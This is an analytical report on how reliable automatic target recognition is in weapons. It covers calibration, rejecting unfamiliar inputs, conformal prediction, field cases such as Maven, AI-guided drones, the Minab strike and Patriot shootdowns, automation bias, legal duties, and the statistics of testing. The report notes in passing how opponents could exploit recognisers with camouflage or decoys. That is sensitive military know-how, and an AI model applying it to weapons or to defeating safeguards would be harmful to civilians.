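Suppose a recogniser labels 80 chips with an average confidence of 95% and gets 72 right, or 90%. It labels another 20 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 14 right, or 70%. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. For risk-averse uses, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* suggests looking at the bin with the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.10 here. A low calibration error alone doesn't make confidence useful. A recogniser that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't separate correct labels from incorrect ones.

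Calibration also depends on what counts as a correct answer. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) studied detecting people in infrared images from drones. A detection usually counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one by enough, often half of their combined area. If a box of 10 by 10 pixels shifts by three pixels both horizontally and vertically, the overlap is only 32%. Training that treats such a detection as an error makes the detector underconfident about people it has found. The paper replaces this yes-or-no test with a continuous score for how well the boxes match.

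It also found that backgrounds affect confidence. Training on data that kept people with their original thermal backgrounds raised a calibration error by 0.023 for the people who stood out least. Mean average precision didn't fall, so a benchmark of detection performance alone would not have shown the increase.

Engineers can also correct a recogniser's confidence scores after training. Isotonic calibration uses held-out images to fit a curve that maps confidence scores to measured accuracy and never falls as the score rises. It needs little computation and no retraining, and it reduced the error further in the infrared study. But the curve is fitted to the held-out images, so in a new scene the same score may go with a much lower accuracy.

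### Rejecting unfamiliar images

A system can also reject images that don't resemble its training data. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) added such a step to recognisers for visible and infrared images. The simplest method rejects an image if its highest class probability is low, but *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) warns that unknown and adversarial images can still get high confidence. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) found in tests on photographs that common methods repeatedly accept unknown objects that resemble a known class. For a military recogniser, such an object might be a civilian truck that looks like an army truck.

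Open-set radar tests often leave some MSTAR classes out of training. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) trained on seven vehicle types and treated the other three as unknown. The unknown types included the T-72, which made the test realistically difficult because the T-62, a similar tank, was among the known ones. But MSTAR's backgrounds differ between types, so a network may reject an unknown vehicle because of the ground around it.

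*JointHRRP-Net* (2026) tested target recognition from jammed radar range profiles, which record echo strength against distance. The network rejects a target as unknown if its features lie too far from those of the known classes. With noise and jamming each ten times as strong as the target's echo, it correctly identified about 76% of known targets, but this figure does not measure how well it rejects unknown ones.

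US Navy and Air Force researchers examined whether unfamiliarity predicts errors. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), they trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types and tested them on real MSTAR images of the same types. The software converted each image into the network's internal feature vector, scaled it to length 1, and measured the distance to the nearest vector from the reference data. It rejected the image if this distance exceeded a threshold that only 1% of the reference data would exceed. The table shows four of the 50 networks, chosen to cover a range of accuracies.

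| Network | Accuracy on all images | Images rejected | Accuracy on accepted images | Accuracy on rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69.0% | 30.2% | 76.3% | 52.2% |
| B | 79.9% | 30.3% | 84.7% | 68.6% |
| C | 81.1% | 15.8% | 82.8% | 72.3% |
| D | 87.2% | 32.1% | 91.7% | 77.8% |

Rejection improved accuracy in every case, but with network D it discarded 336 correct answers to remove 96 of 172 errors. With network A, almost a quarter of the accepted images still had the wrong label.

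On clean simulated images, network B rejected 92% of the set, and it was right more often on the rejected images (91.7%) than on the accepted ones (83.2%). All four networks rejected every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise. The method therefore detects completely foreign inputs, but it predicts errors poorly on radar images of vehicles. Rainey and colleagues conclude that it can't replace measuring accuracy. They didn't test unfamiliar vehicle types, which might give different results.

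### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any trained recogniser and takes four steps:

1. Set aside *n* labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Give each a score *s* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the recogniser assigned to the correct class.
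3. Sort the scores and find the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the accepted error rate. Call it *q*.
4. For a new image, list every class for which 1 − *p* is no greater than *q*.

With 99 calibration images and an error rate of 10%, *q* is the 90th smallest score. If *q* is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 15%. A clear chip might give a set with only "T-72". A doubtful chip with probabilities of 55% for T-72, 30% for T-62 and 10% for a truck gives a set with both tanks. A weapon programmed to attack either tank could act on that set, but a set containing a tank and a bus would be a reason to hold fire.

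The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024) states the condition as exchangeability, meaning that the order of the images carries no information.

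The condition fails in a new scene because the new scores tend to be higher than the old ones. Shaya's ConvNeXt was 96.8% accurate in its training scenes, so a 90% guarantee calibrated there would probably produce sets with at most one label. In the new scenes, the network's first choice was right only 22.8% of the time, so those sets would contain the correct label no more often than that. No set can contain the right label for a vehicle outside the known classes, although an empty set might serve as a warning.

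*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) calls the method "distribution-free", which means that the data can follow any distribution, as long as the calibration data and the new data share it. *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I* (2024) likewise limits the guarantee to data from the same distribution. Engineers could recalibrate in the new place, but they would need labelled images from there, which they may not have in wartime.

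Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average, as *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) explains. If nine in ten calibration images show military vehicles and the rest show civilian ones, the sets could contain the right label for 95% of the military vehicles but only 45% of the civilian ones and still reach 90% overall. Calibrating each class separately would fix this imbalance but requires enough labelled images of every class.

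### The cost of declining to answer

A strict check can reject most of the objects a recogniser would have identified correctly. *Open Horizons* (2025) tested this on ordinary images, with the system set to reject 95% of unknown objects. Using a ResNet-50 and the highest class probability as the score, the system also rejected 87% of the known objects. The best of twelve combinations, which used a vision transformer trained on images and captions, still rejected 38%.

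Requiring similar past examples to agree can be just as wasteful. In the retrieval system by Ramirez and colleagues, the five most similar library chips all showed the right vehicle for only 54% of test chips, although the system's final answer was right for 99%. A rule requiring all five to match the final answer would have rejected nearly half the chips to prevent very few errors.

An opponent can exploit a recogniser that declines to classify unfamiliar objects. Making a truck look unfamiliar is easier than making it look like a bus, since any strange paint, netting or added metal might do. If the weapon holds fire whenever the recogniser declines, this is enough to protect the truck. An opponent can also scatter odd but harmless objects to flood analysts with doubtful cases. Loosening the threshold counters both tactics, but it lets through more of the unfamiliar civilian vehicles that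 the check should have caught.

The consequences of a refusal also depend on what the system can do next. A surveillance aircraft can take another image from a better angle. Shaya's proposed rule, to defer when the nearest training angle is too far away, relies on an analyst to take over the case. A munition in flight may have no data link and only seconds left, so its designers have to decide in advance what it does after a refusal. The check protects nobody if the munition attacks its best guess anyway, but if it breaks off, the opponent's vehicle survives and the munition may be lost.

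A munition that can stay in the air could keep searching, but each new object it examines is another chance to make an error. If its check wrongly accepts 1% of civilian vehicles and the errors are independent, a munition that examines 50 civilian vehicles has about a 40% chance of accepting at least one.

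## What has military use shown about recognition errors and human supervision?

Unlike academic tests of recognisers, accounts of military use usually don't identify the network or the images, or give error rates. The officials and journalists who described the US Air Force's experimental recogniser, the AI-guided drones in Ukraine and Sweden, and Project Maven didn't say whether any of these systems use attention. Some probably do, since attention is common in current vision models, but these cases can't show whether it made an error more or less likely. They are more useful for showing whether failures seen on benchmarks also occur in military systems, and whether human supervisors catch the errors.

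### An Air Force test from a new angle

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental program that looked for surface-to-surface missiles. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy was about 25% but its confidence was about 90%.

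A user who trusted the system's 90% confidence would expect ten errors in every 100 answers but would get 75. Discarding answers below, say, 80% confidence might have removed very few of those errors.

Academic benchmarks show similar drops when only the depression angle changes. In the Air Force test, the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from the angle. Simpson also didn't explain how the testers calculated accuracy. This matters when a scene contains several missiles, because a program that found one missile in four might score 25% without mislabelling anything.

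Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, similarly attributes such failures to having too many training images of one type or vantage point and too few of others. Armed forces may have large archives of overhead images but very little from other directions, and they can't easily photograph an opponent's missiles from every side. More suitable data would probably have raised the accuracy. But users couldn't tell from the program's confidence that the new data differed from its training data, and the same could happen with the next unfamiliar sensor or angle.

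### Project Maven in Afghanistan and Ukraine

Project Maven, an operational system, has a similar problem. The Pentagon began it in 2017 to find objects in drone video, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that, besides recognizing objects in images, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff prepare target lists.

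A 2026 policy paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, describes what happened when this part was used in a new theatre. Its training images came from earlier American operations in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, users tried to track refugees' movements with it and found that it wasn't useful. The developers then added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

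This failure would be expected from ATRNet-STAR's scene test, but the two cases are only loosely comparable. Refugees on the move are a different kind of target from parked vehicles, and the type of imagery may have changed along with the landscape. ARI does not report accuracy before or after the retraining, so it is unknown how large the problem was or how much the retraining helped.

Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg, 2024) gives the best-known accuracy figures for Maven. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These figures are hard to compare with benchmark scores without the test images or the number of false alarms, and later versions of Maven may do better. Still, they show that an operational recogniser could be much less accurate than the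 academic networks that reach 99% on MSTAR.

ARI nevertheless calls Maven the clearest example of target recognition improving accuracy and reducing analysts' errors, but offers no measurements to support this. The study it cites for Maven's effect on analysts' speed and workload dates from 2016, a year before the project began. Maven may well save analysts a great deal of time, but that would not mean they make fewer mistakes.

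### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Maven's recogniser points out objects to analysts, whereas recognisers on attack drones can steer the weapon itself. Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio link between drones and their pilots, and the link often fails just before the drone reaches its target. Terminal guidance lets the drone continue towards the target without the link. In its simplest form, the pilot finds a target in the drone's video and marks it, and software then follows the marked object from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it.

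This kind of software doesn't have to classify anything, so if the pilot marks a bus, the drone flies into it. The software can also make mistakes, for example by losing the marked object behind smoke and following a similar one when the smoke clears.

Other drones add a recogniser. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, describes one called the Bumblebee, from Swift Beat, a company belonging to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Members of Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade have said that its software can pick out a particular target from a library, lock on to it and guide the drone to impact, with or without a pilot. A pilot can still reject the target. Without one, people presumably decide only which targets the software may look for, and where and when to launch. LB.ua doesn't report how often the software picks the wrong object.

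The evidence about Russian drones comes mainly from wreckage. On July 6, 2026, a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, which summarises New York Times reporting, says Ukrainian investigators believe that Russian forces had programmed an approximate target, such as a petrol station, and that an onboard recogniser chose the final aim point. The recogniser could identify objects such as propane tanks and steer the drone towards them without a pilot.

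Kateryna Bondar, an AI researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the Nvidia chips found in the drone the best proof that Russia is experimenting with AI. The chips suggest the drone could run a recogniser, but they don't show what the software did in the last seconds of the flight. The investigators also work for one side in the war. LB.ua states more firmly that the drone chose its target by itself.

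Even if the investigators are right, the deaths weren't clearly the result of a recognition error. Humans had chosen to attack the petrol station, and the drone killed people after failing to reach its target. Identifying every propane tank correctly would have made the attack more precise, but the drone would still have been attacking a petrol station in a city.

### The Swedish trial

In January 2026, a drone on a snowy Swedish test range selected and bombed a vehicle by itself. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), which retells a TechRadar report, describes the test. The ALMA drone, from the arms company BAE Systems, ran software from the Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems. The software detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and flew the drone to it. The drone then dropped an explosive.

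People defined the mission, set its limits and pressed the button that started it. A pilot stood by with a working connection throughout but never took over. The original report, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), adds that the drone relied on a map people had drawn. Under the American directive, a weapon that worked like this would count as autonomous even though a pilot could override it.

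Scaleout uses compact vision models that run on modest hardware. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, describes the computer as a small, off-the-shelf module. A drone therefore doesn't need a data centre or a radio link to choose a target. According to Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026), the demonstration screen showed a military vehicle designated with a probability of 89%, followed by an automatic release.

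That 89% is the model's own confidence, not a measured success rate, and the Air Force program had reported about the same confidence while getting most of its answers wrong. The trial shows that a small drone can carry out the whole sequence, but one successful strike reveals little about how often it would choose correctly. A system that picked the right object only half the time would pass a single trial half the time. The coverage also doesn't mention any earlier attempts, or whether civilian vehicles or decoys were on the range.

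Israel's Harpy, a weapon in service since the 1990s, can choose its own targets, finding and attacking radar transmitters without further instructions. It detects radio emissions of a kind that few civilian objects on a battlefield produce. A drone that works from images, however, has to distinguish military vehicles from everything else that looks like them.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports at least 123 children killed. The known errors had little to do with recognising objects in images, although the strike often comes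 up in arguments about AI targeting.

Torpey summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. American databases had listed the compound as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard for years. By 2017, builders appear to have finished walls and separate entrances that cut the school off from the neighbouring base. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the notes never reached the people who planned the strike.

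Staff fed the outdated record into Maven along with other candidates, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old records and contradictions, although the officials couldn't explain why. According to Σγούρδου (2026), in *CNN: Το φονικό «λάθος» στη Μινάμπ*, CNN had already reported in July that American personnel ignored warnings about old data in the target database. Those warnings may not be the same as the analyst's notes.

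A Palantir spokesperson said that nothing pointed to a failure of its software, and that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. This is consistent with the officials' account, because software can work as designed while its users rely on it for a check it doesn't perform. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that such a check was possible.

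A more accurate image recogniser would not have corrected the target file by itself, because the label "Revolutionary Guard facility" came from people, not from a network classifying an image. A recogniser that could identify playgrounds could have provided evidence against the label, but only if someone had run it on a recent image and compared the result with the file.

The other safeguards were also weak. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Many teams worked in parallel and some preparation came earlier, but Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time to confirm targets. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90% in recent years. At Central Command, which ran the campaign, the civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of the civilian-harm staff reviewed the site.

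A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Accounts of what went wrong inside the American system therefore come mostly from unnamed officials, some of whom may have an interest in blaming the software or its users.

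Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. Lewis thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. At Minab, the wrong record led to a strike even though people were involved between the software's output and the missile launch.

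### Two Patriot shootdowns

The best-known failures of supervision in automated air defence happened long before modern neural networks came into use. Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, used programmed rules to label radar tracks that met certain conditions. Engineers could later trace a mistake to the rule that produced it, which is much harder to do with a learned recogniser.

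In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. ARI reports that the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. A person had almost no chance to discover the error in that time, so it hardly mattered whether the system fired automatically or waited for approval.

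The US Army then tried to restore human control by keeping launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate step. In April, a tactical director ordered Patriot launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. But the order also let the system engage automatically, and it fired a missile that killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The director either didn't know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

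ARI presents the second case as an example of a person merely approving a machine's decision, but its own description suggests that the tactical director gave an order without realising it would cause a launch, rather than approving a recommendation to shoot. A clearer display or better training on the system's modes might have helped, whereas greater scepticism about the target's label might not have. The Tornado case is better evidence that a supervisor can be unable to question a wrong label in time.

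Neither case shows that people alone would have done better. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel, as O'Connor notes, and no AI was involved. A fair test of automation has to compare it with people making the same decision under the same pressure.

### Do supervisors catch errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability justifies. It can lead a person to accept a wrong label, or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. The Minab users who expected Maven to detect stale records seem to have made the second kind of mistake.

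The effect can remove most of the benefit of supervision. Suppose a recogniser sends a supervisor 1,000 reports and 50 of them are wrong. A supervisor who examines each image independently and catches 80% of the errors lets ten through. If the same supervisor accepts half of the reports without looking, they catch only 40% of the errors and let 30 through. And if the supervisor sees only the same outdated file that the software used, they may not catch any of the errors that come from that file, even if they read it carefully.

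In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested reliance on AI by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with possible advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among people with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty and people's self-confidence also affected the results.

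This result is a reason not to assume that a short introduction to AI will make operators more careful. But the experiment compared people who already had different backgrounds, so it doesn't show what would happen if an armed force trained the same people for longer. The participants were also members of the public. Professional operators know their equipment better and face real consequences, but they may have seen the system be right hundreds of times, which could make them more trusting.

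Holbrook and colleagues simulated decisions about whether to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw images of possible targets, judged whether each was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice contained no information. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Having people identify a target before they see the machine's answer therefore does not fully protect against its errors, because the answer can still change their minds. The images were deliberately ambiguous, however, and people might be harder to sway when they can see a target clearly.

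Operators can also trust a system too little. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, work through an invented example in which software recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If the recommendations are hard to understand, controllers may follow them anyway or learn to ignore them all. Larwood and colleagues propose watching for unusual patterns in how often operators accept advice. A supervisor who approved 500 targets in a row would clearly merit a check, although the recogniser might have been right every time. The article doesn't test the method on operators.

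ARI cites research in which people scrutinised automated advice less when they had less time to decide, so it proposes a legal minimum decision time. Extra time helps only if the supervisor has something useful to check. ARI also argues that people should stay involved because they can spot adversarial attacks that algorithms can't. That is plausible for a truck with zebra stripes in a camera image, but less so for a few extra bright points in a radar image or a decoy built to fool people.

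### Heat maps as an aid to supervisors

Showing supervisors a heat map of the image regions behind a recogniser's answer may not be enough for them to catch its errors. In principle, an operator who saw that the label "tank" came from a patch of grass could reject it. *HIVE* (Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can use visual explanations this way. Participants saw a network's predictions on photographs with one of several kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM heat maps. The explanations made them more inclined to trust the network even when it was wrong, and they couldn't reliably use the explanations to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

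A likely reason is that a heat map can be centred on the right object even when the label is wrong. If a recogniser mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, the map may still cover the truck and look sensible to the operator. Heat maps should help more when the network relies on background shortcuts, because the bright area then lies on the ground, but only if the map faithfully shows what the network used.

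Kim and colleagues used ordinary photographs and participants without military training, so trained image analysts might do better. But most people can recognise a bird or a car without help, and a radar chip is much harder to read. An analyst who can't identify the vehicle independently has little basis for judging whether a bright patch on its turret is a good reason to call it a tank. A recent photograph from another sensor would give that analyst information the recogniser hadn't used.

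## How reliable must recognition be for lethal use, and can testing show it?

Supervisors often miss a recogniser's errors, so its own error rate matters. The law of armed conflict sets no upper limit on it. The law places duties on the people who plan and order attacks, and a recogniser can supply only part of the information they need.

### Three legal duties

The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't ratified it but accepts its own versions of the same basic duties.

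Distinction means that attackers may aim only at military targets. An object is a military target if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, to choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to have legal protection. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

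A recogniser's label mainly helps with distinction, and even there a correct label may not be enough. A tank is normally a lawful target, but not if its crew is surrendering. Armies carry wounded soldiers in the same armoured vehicles that carry troops, and a painted red cross doesn't show up in a radar image. Conversely, a truck correctly labelled "civilian truck" can be a lawful target if it is full of ammunition.

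Proportionality depends on what is around the target. A recogniser can correctly identify a tank beside a full hospital, but the label gives no information about the patients. Some methods of making recognisers more robust add to this problem, because they hide the background to stop the network from using it as a shortcut, and this also hides any civilians there. A weapon with such a recogniser would need another source of information about them.

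The treaty also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't define doubt as a probability. So a lawyer can't tell from the treaty whether 89% confidence is enough, even if the recogniser's confidence is well calibrated.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose a weapon's sensor examines 10,000 objects, 20 of which are real targets. The recogniser detects 95% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 9,980 objects. It therefore reports 19 targets and about 100 objects that aren't targets, so only 16% of its reports are right.

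A reported object is probably not a target, because targets are so rare. Before the recogniser looks at an object, the odds that it is a target are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. A target is 95 times as likely as another object to trigger a report, so a report raises the odds to 95 to 499.

| False alarm rate | Correct reports | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | about 100 | 16% |
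| 0.1% | 19 | about 10 | 66% |
| 0.01% | 19 | about 1 | 95% |
| 0.0019% | 19 | about 0.2 | 99% |

Better detection would hardly help, because even if the recogniser found all 20 targets, only 17% of its reports would be right at a 1% false alarm rate. For 99% of its reports to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 52,000 non-targets.

The first recogniser could help an analyst by narrowing 10,000 objects to about 119. But a weapon that attacked everything the recogniser reported would hit the wrong object about five times in six.

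The false alarm rate also doesn't show which objects are mistaken for targets. Two recognisers could have the same rate even if one mistakes rocks for tanks, which wastes ammunition, and the other mistakes buses for tanks, which kills passengers.

### How many tests would be enough?

If a recogniser makes an error with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a limit *p*, testers need enough clean trials that a recogniser at the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

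(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 trials. If the testers allow one error, they need about 4,700 trials, and if they allow two, they need about 6,300.

A good recogniser can easily fail the test that allows no errors. One with a true error rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the permitted rate, would still make at least one error in 63% of such tests. Testers therefore have to run many more trials if they want good systems to pass.

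By the same formula, the single successful strike in the Swedish trial rules out only error rates above 95%. Even if every chip counted as an independent trial, a perfect score on the 2,425 chips of MSTAR's usual test would show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 800. To show that a recogniser raises false alarms on fewer than one in 52,000 non-targets, as the last row of the table requires, testers would have to run it on about 156,000 non-targets without a false alarm.

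Simulation can easily produce the number of images needed for testing, but tests on simulated images mainly measure errors on simulated images. Camus and colleagues trained a network on simulated images, and it misclassified 13% of real MSTAR images.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes independent trials that resemble the weapon's future use. Images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles aren't independent, because a network that misreads one will often misread the next. Suppose a test has 3,000 images, 300 of each of ten vehicles, and errors on images of the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.1. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent images as

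*n*_eff = 3,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.1) ≈ 97

A perfect score on 97 independent trials would show only that the error rate is below about 3%. This estimate is rough because the formula was made for averages, but it shows why the number of different vehicles and places can matter more than the number of images.

An error rate measured in testing can also be wrong for a campaign with a different mix of weather. Suppose a recogniser is wrong once in 2,000 cases on dry ground and once in 20 in snow. If snow makes up 1% of the test, the overall error rate is just below 1 in 1,000. In a winter campaign with snow half the time, it would be about 1 in 40.

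Testers could set a separate limit for each combination of conditions, but this would take many trials. ATRNet-STAR has five kinds of scene and four depression angles. With twelve 30-degree sectors of azimuth, that makes 240 combinations, and 3,000 clean trials for each would total 720,000, without covering weather, damage to the vehicle or new sensors. In practice, engineers would have to assume that some conditions behave alike, and results on the benchmark make it hard to know which ones.

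An opponent also makes the average misleading. A pattern of paint and metal might fool the recogniser every time but turn up by chance on only one vehicle in 10,000. A test of 3,000 random vehicles would have a 74% chance of missing it, but an opponent who discovers the pattern can put it on every truck. It is well worth hiring a team to look for such patterns, but if the team finds nothing, testers still don't have an error rate, because an opponent may look harder.

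Identical copies of one model can all make the same error at once, a risk that the average error rate doesn't show. Suppose 100 munitions each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. If their errors are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one goes wrong, and several failures at once are very unlikely. If all 100 run the same network and face the same situation, there is a 0.1% chance that they all go wrong together. The expected number of errors is 0.1 in both cases, but the second carries a risk of mass casualties. A network that mistakes one model of city bus for a military truck may do so in every munition that encounters such a bus, even if the images differ.

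Human crews also share training and false information, but they differ from one another more than copies of the same model do. Showing the same image to 1,000 copies is still one trial, so it provides no more evidence than showing it to one.

Retraining helps against new paint and decoys, but it produces a different network, which may fail on different inputs. Some of the old test evidence may still apply, but nobody can know how much without testing again. An armed force that updates its recogniser every week to keep up with an opponent would have a week to repeat the tests on each new version.

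### What American policy requires

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers several of these problems. It requires realistic tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Developers must also make AI resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A clock and a navigation system can enforce limits of time and place, but they can't detect when a recogniser has selected the wrong vehicle with high confidence.

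The policy sections give no maximum error rate or "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but they make the department's head of research responsible for overseeing the development of such thresholds. The same official must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI parts of a weapon. For AI, the corresponding task is to write testable requirements for the department's ethical principles and its responsible-AI strategy.

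Weapons must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but don't have to approve each target. The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term that can differ between weapons and situations. So a commander might meet the requirement by launching a munition into an area that holds enemy tanks and no civilian traffic, even if the munition then selects the tanks.

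Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review. These are largely the changes that cause recognisers to fail on benchmarks, so the rule covers the right cases, but someone has to notice the change and judge it substantial. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need, though a recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

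Outsiders can't easily check how well this works. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2023 that the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). A congressional watchdog did look at how the Pentagon follows its broader AI guidelines, and officials told it that AI projects don't always follow them closely (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The projects it surveyed included target recognition and counter-camouflage, though these weren't necessarily the ones that departed from the guidelines.

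The policy may be about to change. CSIS notes that the presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No revised text seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. The Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so the committees may know more.

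US Senator Gallego (2026) objected to the deadline in a letter a week after the memorandum, asking how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and civilian harm if it shortened testing to field weapons faster. A yearly review could keep the rules up to date with new technology, but it could also give each administration a regular chance to loosen them.

### International talks

International rules are less developed. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN arms convention for more than a decade without agreeing on how to define them. In 2023 the UN set out to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to Just Security. A group of government experts was still discussing draft text in 2025, and the dispute over definitions is a major reason progress has been slow.

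The forum works by consensus, so a single country can block a text. The US government did not support a ban as of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. In November 2023 the State Department issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. A year later 58 states had endorsed it, but it doesn't bind them as a treaty would. Without a dedicated treaty, autonomous weapons fall under the same general law of armed conflict as other weapons.

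### Is it enough to be better than a person?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that recognition should not have to be perfect, because people also misidentify targets, especially when frightened or tired. A munition with no crew can hold fire, because nobody aboard will die if it waits too long. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued in a 2018 white paper that automated functions could help weapons hit military targets "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". If this is right, insisting on a human decision could lead to more civilian deaths.

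How much testing is needed depends heavily on the standard. The American soldiers Manson described identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, and a recogniser would need only 18 independent trials without an error to show an error rate below their 16%. But that would be the wrong comparison, because what matters most for civilians is how often soldiers mistake a civilian object for a target in the same conditions and under the same pressure. That rate is much harder to measure.

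A weapon with a lower error rate can still cause more deaths if it is used more often. Suppose a recogniser makes half as many errors per attack as people do, but its speed lets an armed force carry out three times as many attacks. The number of mistaken attacks then rises by 50%. Supporters could answer that the extra attacks might shorten the war, but an accuracy test can't show whether they would.

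A second position is that testing can be adequate in bounded settings, such as defending a ship against missiles. Few civilian objects fly towards a warship at several times the speed of sound. If 10 of 20 approaching objects are missiles, the recogniser with 95% detection and a 1% false alarm rate is right in 99% of its reports, compared with 16% in the earlier example, where the same recogniser met far more non-targets. The test conditions are also easier to list.

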